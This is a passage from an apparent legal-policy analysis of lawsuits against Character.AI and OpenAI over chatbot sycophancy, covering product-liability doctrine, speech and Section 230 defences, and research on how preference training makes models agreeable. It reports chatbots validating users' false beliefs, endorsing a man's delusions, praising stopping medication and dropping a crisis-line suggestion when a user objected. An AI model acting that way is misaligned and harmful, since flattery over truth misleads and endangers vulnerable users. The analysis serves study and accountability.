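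Her list of design choices is more relevant to a sycophancy claim because it includes the Characters' stutters and "Uhm"s. A jury can decide whether an app should check ages without reading any conversations, but these mannerisms appear only in what the Characters write. Conway thus treated at least one pattern of wording as a design choice. A plaintiff could argue that sycophancy is one too, because it is also a pattern that runs through many conversations. The company would answer that removing "Uhm" from a sentence doesn't change its meaning, but removing praise for stopping a medicine does. Conway did not have to choose between these arguments.

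Conway's discussion of Google helps plaintiffs a little more. A company that supplies a defective part can be liable for the finished product, and Garcia alleged that Google had originally built Character.AI's underlying model. Conway let that claim proceed and identified the alleged defect as the "anthropomorphic nature" of the language model. At this early stage, then, she was willing to treat a model as a component that could make an app defective. But Google had mainly disputed whether it supplied or helped integrate any component, so she had little reason to consider what makes a model defective.

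The negligence claim did not depend on any of this. Conway found that the defendants had a duty of care because, on Garcia's allegations, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, but the trial judge can certify an early appeal on an important and disputed legal question. The defense asked Conway to do so, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway refused, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the January 2026 settlement prevented the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above hers, from reviewing the ruling.

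### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The next important ruling could come from San Francisco. California's coordination procedure puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, while the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The order covered twelve cases because plaintiffs had filed more in the meantime.

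Five of the original eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In the other three, the users survived and are suing for themselves. The petitioners describe ChatGPT as a product throughout and allege that its design fostered psychological dependence. They blame features including its memory, human-like manner, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions." They also say that all eight cases involve the same version of ChatGPT. If so, evidence about how often that version flattered people could be useful in every case.

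Murphy's order paused the cases until they had a permanent coordination judge, and it barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the cases, some of which also include claims against Microsoft. There were about two dozen cases at the time of a July hearing, where the plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In early August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

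By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer by early December, so whether ChatGPT is a product remains undecided in those cases. The plaintiffs' allegations about its sycophancy also remain unproven.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their accusations resemble those the states made against Meta.

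A federal judge may also reach the threshold defenses before Schulman does. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after talking with the chatbot for hundreds of hours. The estate blames the chatbot's sycophancy and a memory feature that carried his earlier conversations into new ones. A separate suit over his mother's death is among the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

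OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. Federal judges can do so in exceptional circumstances, but Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. For instance, a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known more about the risk of self-harm than of violence against others, or the reverse. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or has a defect. Because he let the federal case continue, two judges in the same city could answer those questions differently for the same model.

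### Is a chatbot a service?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to the National Law Review. The description fits how ChatGPT is delivered. Users never receive a copy of the model, which stays on OpenAI's computers and can be changed overnight, and the model writes each reply for one person. Judge Kuhl relied on similar points about direct dealings and individual tailoring when she held that social media platforms were not products.

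OpenAI could also rely on *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), in which the California Supreme Court held that a pharmacy was not strictly liable for a harmful drug it had dispensed, because a pharmacist provides a professional service. Talking to someone about whether to keep taking a drug seems even more like a service than filling a prescription, because a ChatGPT user receives no physical object.

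But the pharmacy had not made the drug. The customer could still sue the manufacturer, and the drug was still a product even though the pharmacist was treated as a service provider. OpenAI is in the position of both manufacturer and pharmacy, since it trains the model and runs the website where people use it. A court could accept that running ChatGPT is a service and still ask whether the model is a product. OpenAI also supplies one model to all its users, whereas a pharmacist exercises personal judgment about each customer. The petitioners cite the company's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

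The argument about remote servers seems weaker. Electricity also comes from equipment that the customer never owns or sees, and California courts have treated it as a product. If the method of delivery decided whether software was a product, a company could avoid strict liability by moving its software from the customer's computer to its own, even if the software behaved identically.

Winning on this point would help OpenAI less than it might appear. The negligence claims would continue, as they did for K.G.M., and a jury that hears OpenAI describe its chatbot as a service might well ask what a competent human adviser would have said to a man who thought his mother was plotting against him. Soelberg's estate already accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license.

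### Why Conway did not call the replies speech

The speech defense is more dangerous for plaintiffs because it can defeat negligence claims as well. The First Amendment restricts government, including courts that award damages for speech. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Its lawyer Jonathan Blavin told the Daily Journal that it bars "such attempted regulation via tort law."

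Conway first considered whose rights were at stake, noting that a chatbot is not a person and has no First Amendment rights. Character Technologies relied instead on its users' right to receive speech. People usually cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but judges often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped men under 21, but not women of the same age, from buying weak beer. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit could restrict the speech its users received.

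Conway then asked whether there was any speech for users to receive. The company compared its Characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected as speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). She found the comparison incomplete because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," whereas the Supreme Court had explained how games communicate ideas through features such as plot and dialogue.

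Conway found more guidance in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, about social media companies that remove users' posts. Barrett thought a company expresses a choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position. She was less sure about a company that leaves an AI system to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them, because perhaps no person has then chosen to exclude any message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

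The ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech. The company could have raised the defense again with more evidence about how people make and use the Characters. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points to the words "at this stage" and describes the judge as uncomfortable with how new the legal question was.

### The case for protection

Conway's critics have a good argument that she answered the wrong question. Barrett asked whether a company expresses itself when an AI system makes its decisions, which matters if the company claims its own right to speak. Character Technologies instead relied on its users' right to listen. People can get ideas from an anonymous pamphlet, and they get ideas from chatbots too. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers." Once she accepted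 that listeners' rights were at stake, she needed to explain why the lack of a human author should matter to the listener, and she did not really do so.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it surprising and unfortunate that Characters may not be engaging in speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

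The older cases mostly favor the defense. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by a teenager who blamed television violence for a killing he had committed. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother lost a suit against the makers of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of school shooting victims lost a suit against companies whose games, films and websites the killer had used. The closest California precedent is probably *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). A 19-year-old had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, and the appeals court held that the First Amendment barred his family's claims against the singer and his record company.

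Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Bloomberg Government that most great literature is emotionally manipulative. *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and Volokh does not think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was reasonable. He worries about authors having to write for the tiny fraction of their audience that might be harmed.

In one of the newest San Francisco cases, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026. Habib says that the words "eudaimonia," a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). He also alleges that the chatbot romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. Nobody could successfully sue a publisher for selling the Stoics' works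 to a teenager, and OpenAI could argue that the family is objecting to the same ideas. But the family alleges that ChatGPT produced these statements to deepen the boy's engagement, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he began to express suicidal thoughts.

That second allegation shows why the older cases may not fully apply. Shakespeare did not know who would see his play and could not change the ending for one troubled member of the audience, whereas a chatbot composes its reply after the user has described their situation. A developer could therefore make the model more careful with someone who mentions suicide without taking anything away from other users. This would address much of Volokh's concern, but not all of it, because an adult writing a novel about suicide might still be treated as a patient.

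California courts have also held a speaker liable for encouraging specific dangerous behavior. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener who found its traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense. The court in *McCollum* distinguished that case because Osbourne had not urged listeners in his songs to act immediately. A chatbot's encouragement of one person to act on a plan is closer to the station's contest than to Osbourne's songs, though hours of discussion about Stoicism could be closer to the songs.

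These cases might survive a ruling that chatbot output is speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out that some speech, such as incitement, has no constitutional protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Four of the first eight San Francisco suits rely partly on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This argument would probably not help the user in the medication case, because praising a foolish medical decision is not a crime.

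### Viewpoint or function?

The First Amendment gives some of its strongest protection against laws that favor one side of a debate. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. A sycophancy claim might also let courts control opinions, though much less obviously. If a jury makes a developer pay because its model praised someone for stopping a medicine, other developers have a reason to make their models tell people to keep taking their medicines. Some people disagree with that advice, and a few may be right about their own treatment.

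The best answer to the First Amendment objection is that a sycophantic model tends to agree with whatever the user has already said, rather than favoring one view about medicines. It might praise one person for stopping a drug and another for refusing to stop. A plaintiff's expert could test this by giving the model the same medical facts many times and changing only what the user wants to do. If the advice changes with the user's wishes, the plaintiff is complaining about how the model selects its answers, and a rule against that would apply equally to every opinion. If the model praises people who stop their medicine but criticizes people who continue, its output is closer to expressing a viewpoint, and the objection becomes stronger.

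The test does not fully remove the objection. People sue when a chatbot's agreement harms them, not when its flattery persuades them to take their medication, so damages would fall mostly on one kind of sycophantic reply even if the legal rule were neutral. Developers might respond by making their models cautious about medical decisions without reducing their general tendency to agree. A neutral rule that affects speech must also satisfy some constitutional test, although usually an easier one.

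Professional advice is a useful comparison. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), which Conway cited, the Eleventh Circuit treated what therapists say to clients as speech and sided with therapists who challenged local bans on talk therapy aimed at changing minors' sexual orientation. Yet patients can still sue a therapist or doctor for malpractice over careless advice, and the Supreme Court has described such suits as a traditional form of regulation. The law can apparently require an adviser to be competent without prescribing the adviser's opinions. A claim that a chatbot agrees with people regardless of the facts concerns competence, so it should survive more easily than a claim that the chatbot expressed a bad idea.

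Plaintiffs also have to keep their arguments consistent. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families in both the Character.AI and the OpenAI cases, told Bloomberg Government that a developer sets rough parameters for a chatbot and then "it's on its own," so its output does not communicate anyone's thoughts. Discussing the OpenAI cases in 2026, he blamed "deliberate design decisions," according to The San Francisco Focal. The first statement supports the argument that chatbot output is not protected speech, while the second supports the claim that the design was defective. They are compatible if the developer chose the model's general tendency but nobody chose its individual sentences. That is roughly how training works, although a jury may need some persuading that a company can be responsible for the tendency without being the author of the sentences.

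### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 covers only information that came from "another information content provider." The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be content providers for the same words, and a company loses its immunity for words it helped create.

This language seems to favor plaintiffs when applied to an ordinary chatbot reply. In the medication case, the praise came only from the chatbot. During the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or analyzing other people's content and would not be protected. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force.

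The immunity defense has played little part in these cases so far. Bloomberg Government reported that no one had raised it in the chatbot suits as of October 2025. The Daily Journal had reported in August 2025 that the defense does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, but the law is not that settled. In May 2026, the National Law Review still expected that AI companies might raise it.

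Chatbot developers would have some arguments for immunity. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, conclude that whether immunity applies depends on the technical details of a system. Some systems look up web pages and quote them, and their output resembles the extracts that search engines show under each link. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune when its automatically generated extract made an innocent man appear to have been involved in a child indecency case. Google had shortened someone else's text but had not added to it. If a chatbot repeated a dangerous passage from a medical forum word for word, its developer could make much the same argument.

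The argument for immunity gets harder to make as the model does more of the writing. A developer could say that everything a model produces derives from text other people wrote, because the model learned to write from that text. But novelists also learn to write by reading, and nobody would call their books information provided by other novelists. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose blanket immunity for AI systems and warn that the rules courts adopt will influence how developers design those systems. If quoting brought immunity and composing did not, for example, developers might prefer systems that repeat harmful text verbatim to systems that rewrite it more safely.

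Sycophancy gives the developer one more argument, because a sycophantic reply often repeats what the user has said. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website does not become a content provider merely by offering neutral tools that people misuse. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT reflected Soelberg's own beliefs back to him and that he was the source of the delusion. This argument is strongest where ChatGPT summarized what he had written and weak where it endorsed his beliefs. If a man says he fears that his mother is plotting against him and the chatbot tells him he is right, that agreement comes from the chatbot. The argument is also weak for user-made Characters on Character.AI, which Garcia alleged depended mainly on the company's programming and training data and only partly on what the user had typed.

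The speech defense makes immunity even harder to claim. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to her 10-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. A developer that defends its chatbot's replies as its own protected expression will have difficulty arguing that they are someone else's information under Section 230. Character Technologies avoided part of this problem by relying on its users' right to listen.

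A plaintiff could also use the reasoning in *Lemmon* to argue that the claim concerns a designer's duty, not a publisher's. That argument would matter most for a chatbot that quotes other people. If the model composed the reply itself, the developer would already have difficulty showing that someone else provided the content, as immunity requires. Preference training adds to that difficulty because the developer decided which replies to reward, and users who pressed thumbs-up only rated sentences the model had already written.

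## Whether a learned disposition counts as a design

A chatbot learns to flatter people in training, whereas in older software a programmer would have written a line of code telling it to. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) describes the behavior of traditional software as "entirely defined by the code written by programmers," whereas a generative model works largely as a black box. Someone injured by a badly programmed pill dispenser could hire an expert to find the faulty instruction. The user in the medication case has no such instruction to find, so they must first say what the design of a language model is.

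The answer largely determines whether sycophancy can be a design defect, a manufacturing defect or either.

### What the design could be

The design could be the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Everyone using the same version of a chatbot uses copies of the same weights. If the weights are the design, every intact copy matches it exactly, and sycophancy can only be a design defect.

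Sycophancy seems to be a property of the weights. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers in three small open models. They artificially strengthened the pattern and had another model score the replies for sycophancy. On 20 test prompts, the average score rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 in one model and from 21.5 to 41.8 in another, but barely changed in the third. Still, no engineer chose the weights individually, and nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a drawing.

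People do choose the training recipe, which includes the text the model learns from, the example replies it imitates, the replies that earn a reward and how heavily each reward counts. This is closer to ordinary engineering, where a bridge designer controls how far the bridge sways in the wind only indirectly, by choosing the span and the steel. If the recipe is the design, the weights are what the developer makes from it, and a training run that failed to follow the recipe could produce a manufacturing defect.

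The system prompt and features such as memory are the easiest to recognize as design, because employees write or build them directly. They can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) gave 14 models messages from fictional users that invited undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different fictional user also raised it, so the effect does not depend entirely on matching the user's own views.

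The last candidate is a published behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It looks the most like a traditional design document. But treating it as the design creates a puzzle, because OpenAI says the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy.

It makes most sense to treat the training recipe and the product features together as the design, because the developer chose them and could have chosen differently. Plaintiffs tend to plead something looser. Tech Justice Law filed its *Complaint* in San Francisco on behalf of the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old who died by suicide in July 2025. The *Complaint* lists GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and sycophancy together as design features. OpenAI can turn memory on or off but can't do the same with sycophancy, so Carrier's mother would probably have to identify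 the training decisions behind it.

### Why training makes models agreeable

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If raters are slightly more likely to choose replies that match their own views, the preference model gives agreement a higher score, and training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users, even those who are wrong.

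Much of the evidence for this explanation goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. The assistants commented more warmly on a piece of writing if the user said they liked it and more harshly if the user said they disliked it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet.

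Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But a single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favored truthfulness.

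In a further test on 266 misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

When Sharma and colleagues optimized replies against the preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The model that became Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. People often cite the paper as proof that preference training causes sycophancy, but that overstates the result.

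*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematically when preference training increases sycophancy. In the paper's idealized model, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreement with false beliefs is positively correlated with that multiplier among the starting model's replies.

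Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, or a rate of 40%. With β = 2, the rate is 65%. The developer sets β, so it has some control over how much a bias in the reward changes the model's behavior. But a model that never agreed with false beliefs would not start doing so, because training multiplies the starting odds, which are zero.

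The starting tendency therefore matters a great deal, and recent work suggests it can be large. Yang and colleagues studied three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models are small, however, and they had learned to imitate example replies, many of them written by more advanced models that had gone through preference training. Preference training could therefore still have been an indirect cause of their sycophancy.

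Sycophancy can spread from one model to another. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used pairs of "teacher" models to generate replies for preference training. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement strongly predicted how sycophantic the newly trained model became, even with neutral data. The same kind of transfer occurred with seven training methods.

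Researchers also disagree about the cause partly because they measure different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, some only pretrained and others trained further. Even the models that were only pretrained leaned toward a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and they leaned further when the claim came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterward. Every version with further training gave in to objections more often than the pretrained model it came from.

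Alice Carrier's mother describes something close to giving in to objections. She alleges that GPT-4o suggested a crisis line, then agreed with Alice's criticisms and dropped the suggestion when Alice objected.

The choice of rating data also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public collections of human ratings and found a weak overall preference for agreeable replies, often when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters on the public voting site Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while raters in the Community Alignment collection slightly favored the less agreeable one.

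A plaintiff who blames user ratings for a particular model's sycophancy could therefore be wrong about the cause. That would not help the developer much, because it also chose the example replies, the teacher models and the rating data. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that blaming preference training tends to attribute responsibility for sycophancy to users, while their own results point toward developers' decisions about data.

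### The April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest public example of a training choice changing a disposition. OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive. It combined a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that combining them made the model sycophantic.

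OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

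OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It quickly changed the system prompt, then took about 24 hours to fully restore the earlier model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." In a longer account on May 2, it added that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

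OpenAI's rollback is useful evidence for plaintiffs because it resembles an experiment. OpenAI changed how it trained the model, the model became more sycophantic, and restoring the old version reversed the change. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no sycophancy rate for either version.

The episode also lasted only a few days. Alice Carrier died more than two months after the rollback, so her mother would have to show that the later versions were also excessively sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored model as "more balanced," but that compares it with the withdrawn one and is little evidence of how sycophantic it still was.

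### Design defect or manufacturing defect?

A tendency that every copy of a model shares looks like a design defect. If the training recipe is the design, the April update is a fairly simple example. OpenAI apparently trained the model as planned, and the plan gave too much weight to short-term approval. A plaintiff would then have to meet whichever design-defect test the state uses.

If the Model Spec counts as the manufacturer's "design or specifications" under California's jury instruction, a flattering model departs from it and could have a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect. This may be true even if every copy is equally flattering. Similarly, if a factory builds a supplier's weak steel into every truck it makes that year, all of those trucks depart from the design drawings.

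This reading would make the medication case much easier to prove. The user would need to show what the specification required, that the model fell short of it, and that this caused the hospital stay. The jury would not weigh the benefits of an agreeable chatbot, the user would not have to propose a better one, and OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Tiburicio Ledesma needed evidence that his truck deviated from Ford's specifications, while a chatbot user could start with a document the developer had published.

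However, the manufacturing reading is probably too broad. A specification for a truck might say how tightly to fasten a bolt, whereas a statement that the axle should not break would be a goal. The Model Spec's position on sycophancy is more like the goal, and OpenAI itself refers to the document as a statement of its goals. If missing a goal counted as a manufacturing defect, nearly every design defect would also be one, because companies do not usually intend their products to injure people. Developers could also protect themselves by publishing vaguer specifications, or none.

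It is also hard to say when a model has departed from a behavior specification. An engineer can measure a bolt against a permitted range, but a document that discourages sycophancy does not say whether flattery in 1% of conversations is acceptable. Its instructions may also conflict. For *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), two annotators matched developers' published documents to character traits. Obedience was among the traits they found most often in OpenAI's Model Spec, partly because the document tells models to obey users. OpenAI could argue that an overly agreeable model had followed this part of the document too closely.

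A narrower manufacturing claim would avoid most of these problems. If a coding error reversed a reward, so that training favored flattery the developer meant to penalize, the finished weights would differ from those the developer planned, even though every copy was identical. A plaintiff could rarely know about such an error before seeing internal documents, which is a reason to plead both design and manufacturing defects at first. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the April update mentions such an error.

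Carrier's mother has not pleaded a manufacturing defect, which would require showing that the product departed from its intended design. Her complaint alleges that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended," which supports her request for punitive damages but would be hard to reconcile with a manufacturing defect claim. OpenAI has said that the April behavior was unintended. That position helps it resist punitive damages but makes a manufacturing defect claim more plausible.

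The Model Spec is more useful as evidence in a design case. It shows that OpenAI recognized sycophancy as a problem, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that flattery was an intended benefit. It could also help show that a less sycophantic model would still have been the product OpenAI wanted to sell.

### Does it matter that nobody chose the behavior?

A developer could object that a design is something people choose. A truck designer decides where the fuel tank goes, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that ChatGPT should praise people for stopping their medicine. The findings of Blank and colleagues give this objection some support, because a developer could read its preference data, see nothing sycophantic, and still end up with a sycophantic model.

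But nobody decides that a fuel tank should burst, either. Engineers decide where to put the tank, and the danger follows from that decision. Under defect law, courts judge the resulting product, whether or not the seller intended the danger. Section 402A makes even careful sellers liable, so it would be strange if lack of intent were a defense.

California also bars one version of the objection, since section 1714.46(b) of its Civil Code, cited in the complaint from Tech Justice Law, prevents a company that developed an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The section does not classify a learned tendency as a design, and plaintiffs must still prove a defect and causation.

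The objection is stronger where liability depends on what the developer could have foreseen, as it does in negligence and under the Third Restatement. A company might have a defense if its model developed a harmful tendency nobody had seen before. But sycophancy was already known by April 2025. Sharma and colleagues had published their results in 2023, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk. The kind of transfer Blank and colleagues described in 2026 would have been harder to predict. Even so, a developer can test a finished model for sycophancy without understanding what caused it.

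Courts may not need a new legal category for learned dispositions. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing general rules, including tort law, can usually deal with new technology. That seems right for classifying sycophancy, since a court would only have to accept that deciding what to reward is a way of designing a product. Atkinson and Morrison are less confident in the existing rules, partly because a model's inner workings are so hard to see. That concern applies more to proving that a model has a disposition than to classifying the disposition as a design.

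### How a plaintiff would prove a disposition

Repeated sampling provides the most direct evidence. If an expert sends the medication message to the model 100 times and gets praise 30 times, the true rate for that message is probably between 21% and 39%. With 1,000 attempts and the same proportion, the range narrows to 27–33%. But this rate applies to only one message, so the expert should also vary the wording, the medicine and the user's reasons for stopping.

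The expert must then show that the praise is sycophantic. A model might praise the decision because its training data contained bad medical information, which would be a different flaw. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping a piece of writing the same and changing only whether the user claimed to like it. The test that could answer the First Amendment objection would work here too, because it varies only the user's wishes.

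Agreement can also be correct, since some people should stop taking a medicine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label whether each user claim is valid before judging the reply. They rate replies on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and count a reply as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for some correction. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 examples, and a panel of experts on 93% of another 99. In a lawsuit, doctors would probably have to label the medical claims, and the developer would question the grader's mistakes.

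A model's sycophancy score can depend heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues gave the finished version of one model, OLMo 3, three tests. It scored 68% on a test of abandoning correct answers, 87% on a test of flattering advice and 94% on a test of agreeing with users' opinions. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because a neutral model would score about 50% on the opinion test. Still, two honest experts who chose different tests could give a jury very different numbers for the same model.

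Yao and colleagues also point out that a model will change its answers less often if it holds them more firmly to begin with, even if users' claims influence it just as much. A low rate of changed answers on easy questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on harder ones.

A court should probably give the most weight to tests that resemble the injured person's conversation. If that person had used ChatGPT for months with memory turned on, testing a new account with no saved memories could understate the problem.

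Asking the chatbot whether it is sycophantic would be much less useful. Prama and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits and found a gap between those ratings and the models' behavior. A yes would be especially weak evidence, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever the user suggests.

A plaintiff could fill some of the gaps by asking in discovery for the reward signals and their weights, the results of user trials, the expert testers' notes and the reasons for the launch decision. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so there may be no official sycophancy rate for that version. The lack of a test makes the disposition harder to measure but supports a claim that the company was careless. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, so plaintiffs suing over later versions may find better records.

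The hardest practical problem is that the model may change after the injury. The April version was available for only a few days, and its system prompt changed during that time. During the rollback, ChatGPT may have been running different models for different users at the same time. Carrier's mother alleges that OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly between November 2024 and July 2025.

To reproduce an old conversation properly, an expert would need the weights and system prompt from that day, the user's saved memories and the settings that control randomness. The public app will not provide these. Weights are files that a company can keep, and OpenAI still had the previous version to restore in April. A plaintiff's lawyers should therefore ask the company as early as possible to preserve the relevant version. If it no longer exists, they could use other people's stored conversations with it,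 which would raise privacy problems, or test the closest surviving version, which might behave differently.

Carrier's mother also alleges that in March 2024 an earlier version of ChatGPT answered Alice's questions about suicidal thoughts appropriately, encouraging her to contact someone she trusted or a crisis line, and that GPT-4o handled similar conversations much worse in the summer of 2025. The new model could explain the difference, but Alice's messages had changed too, and by then ChatGPT had a memory feature. An expert could separate these explanations by giving both sets of messages to both versions, with and without the saved memories, if OpenAI still has them.

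## Weighing the risks and benefits of an agreeable model

A plaintiff who proves that training made a chatbot sycophantic must still show that this design is defective. Courts usually decide that by asking whether the design is less safe than ordinary consumers expect (the consumer expectations test) or whether its risks outweigh its benefits (the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test).

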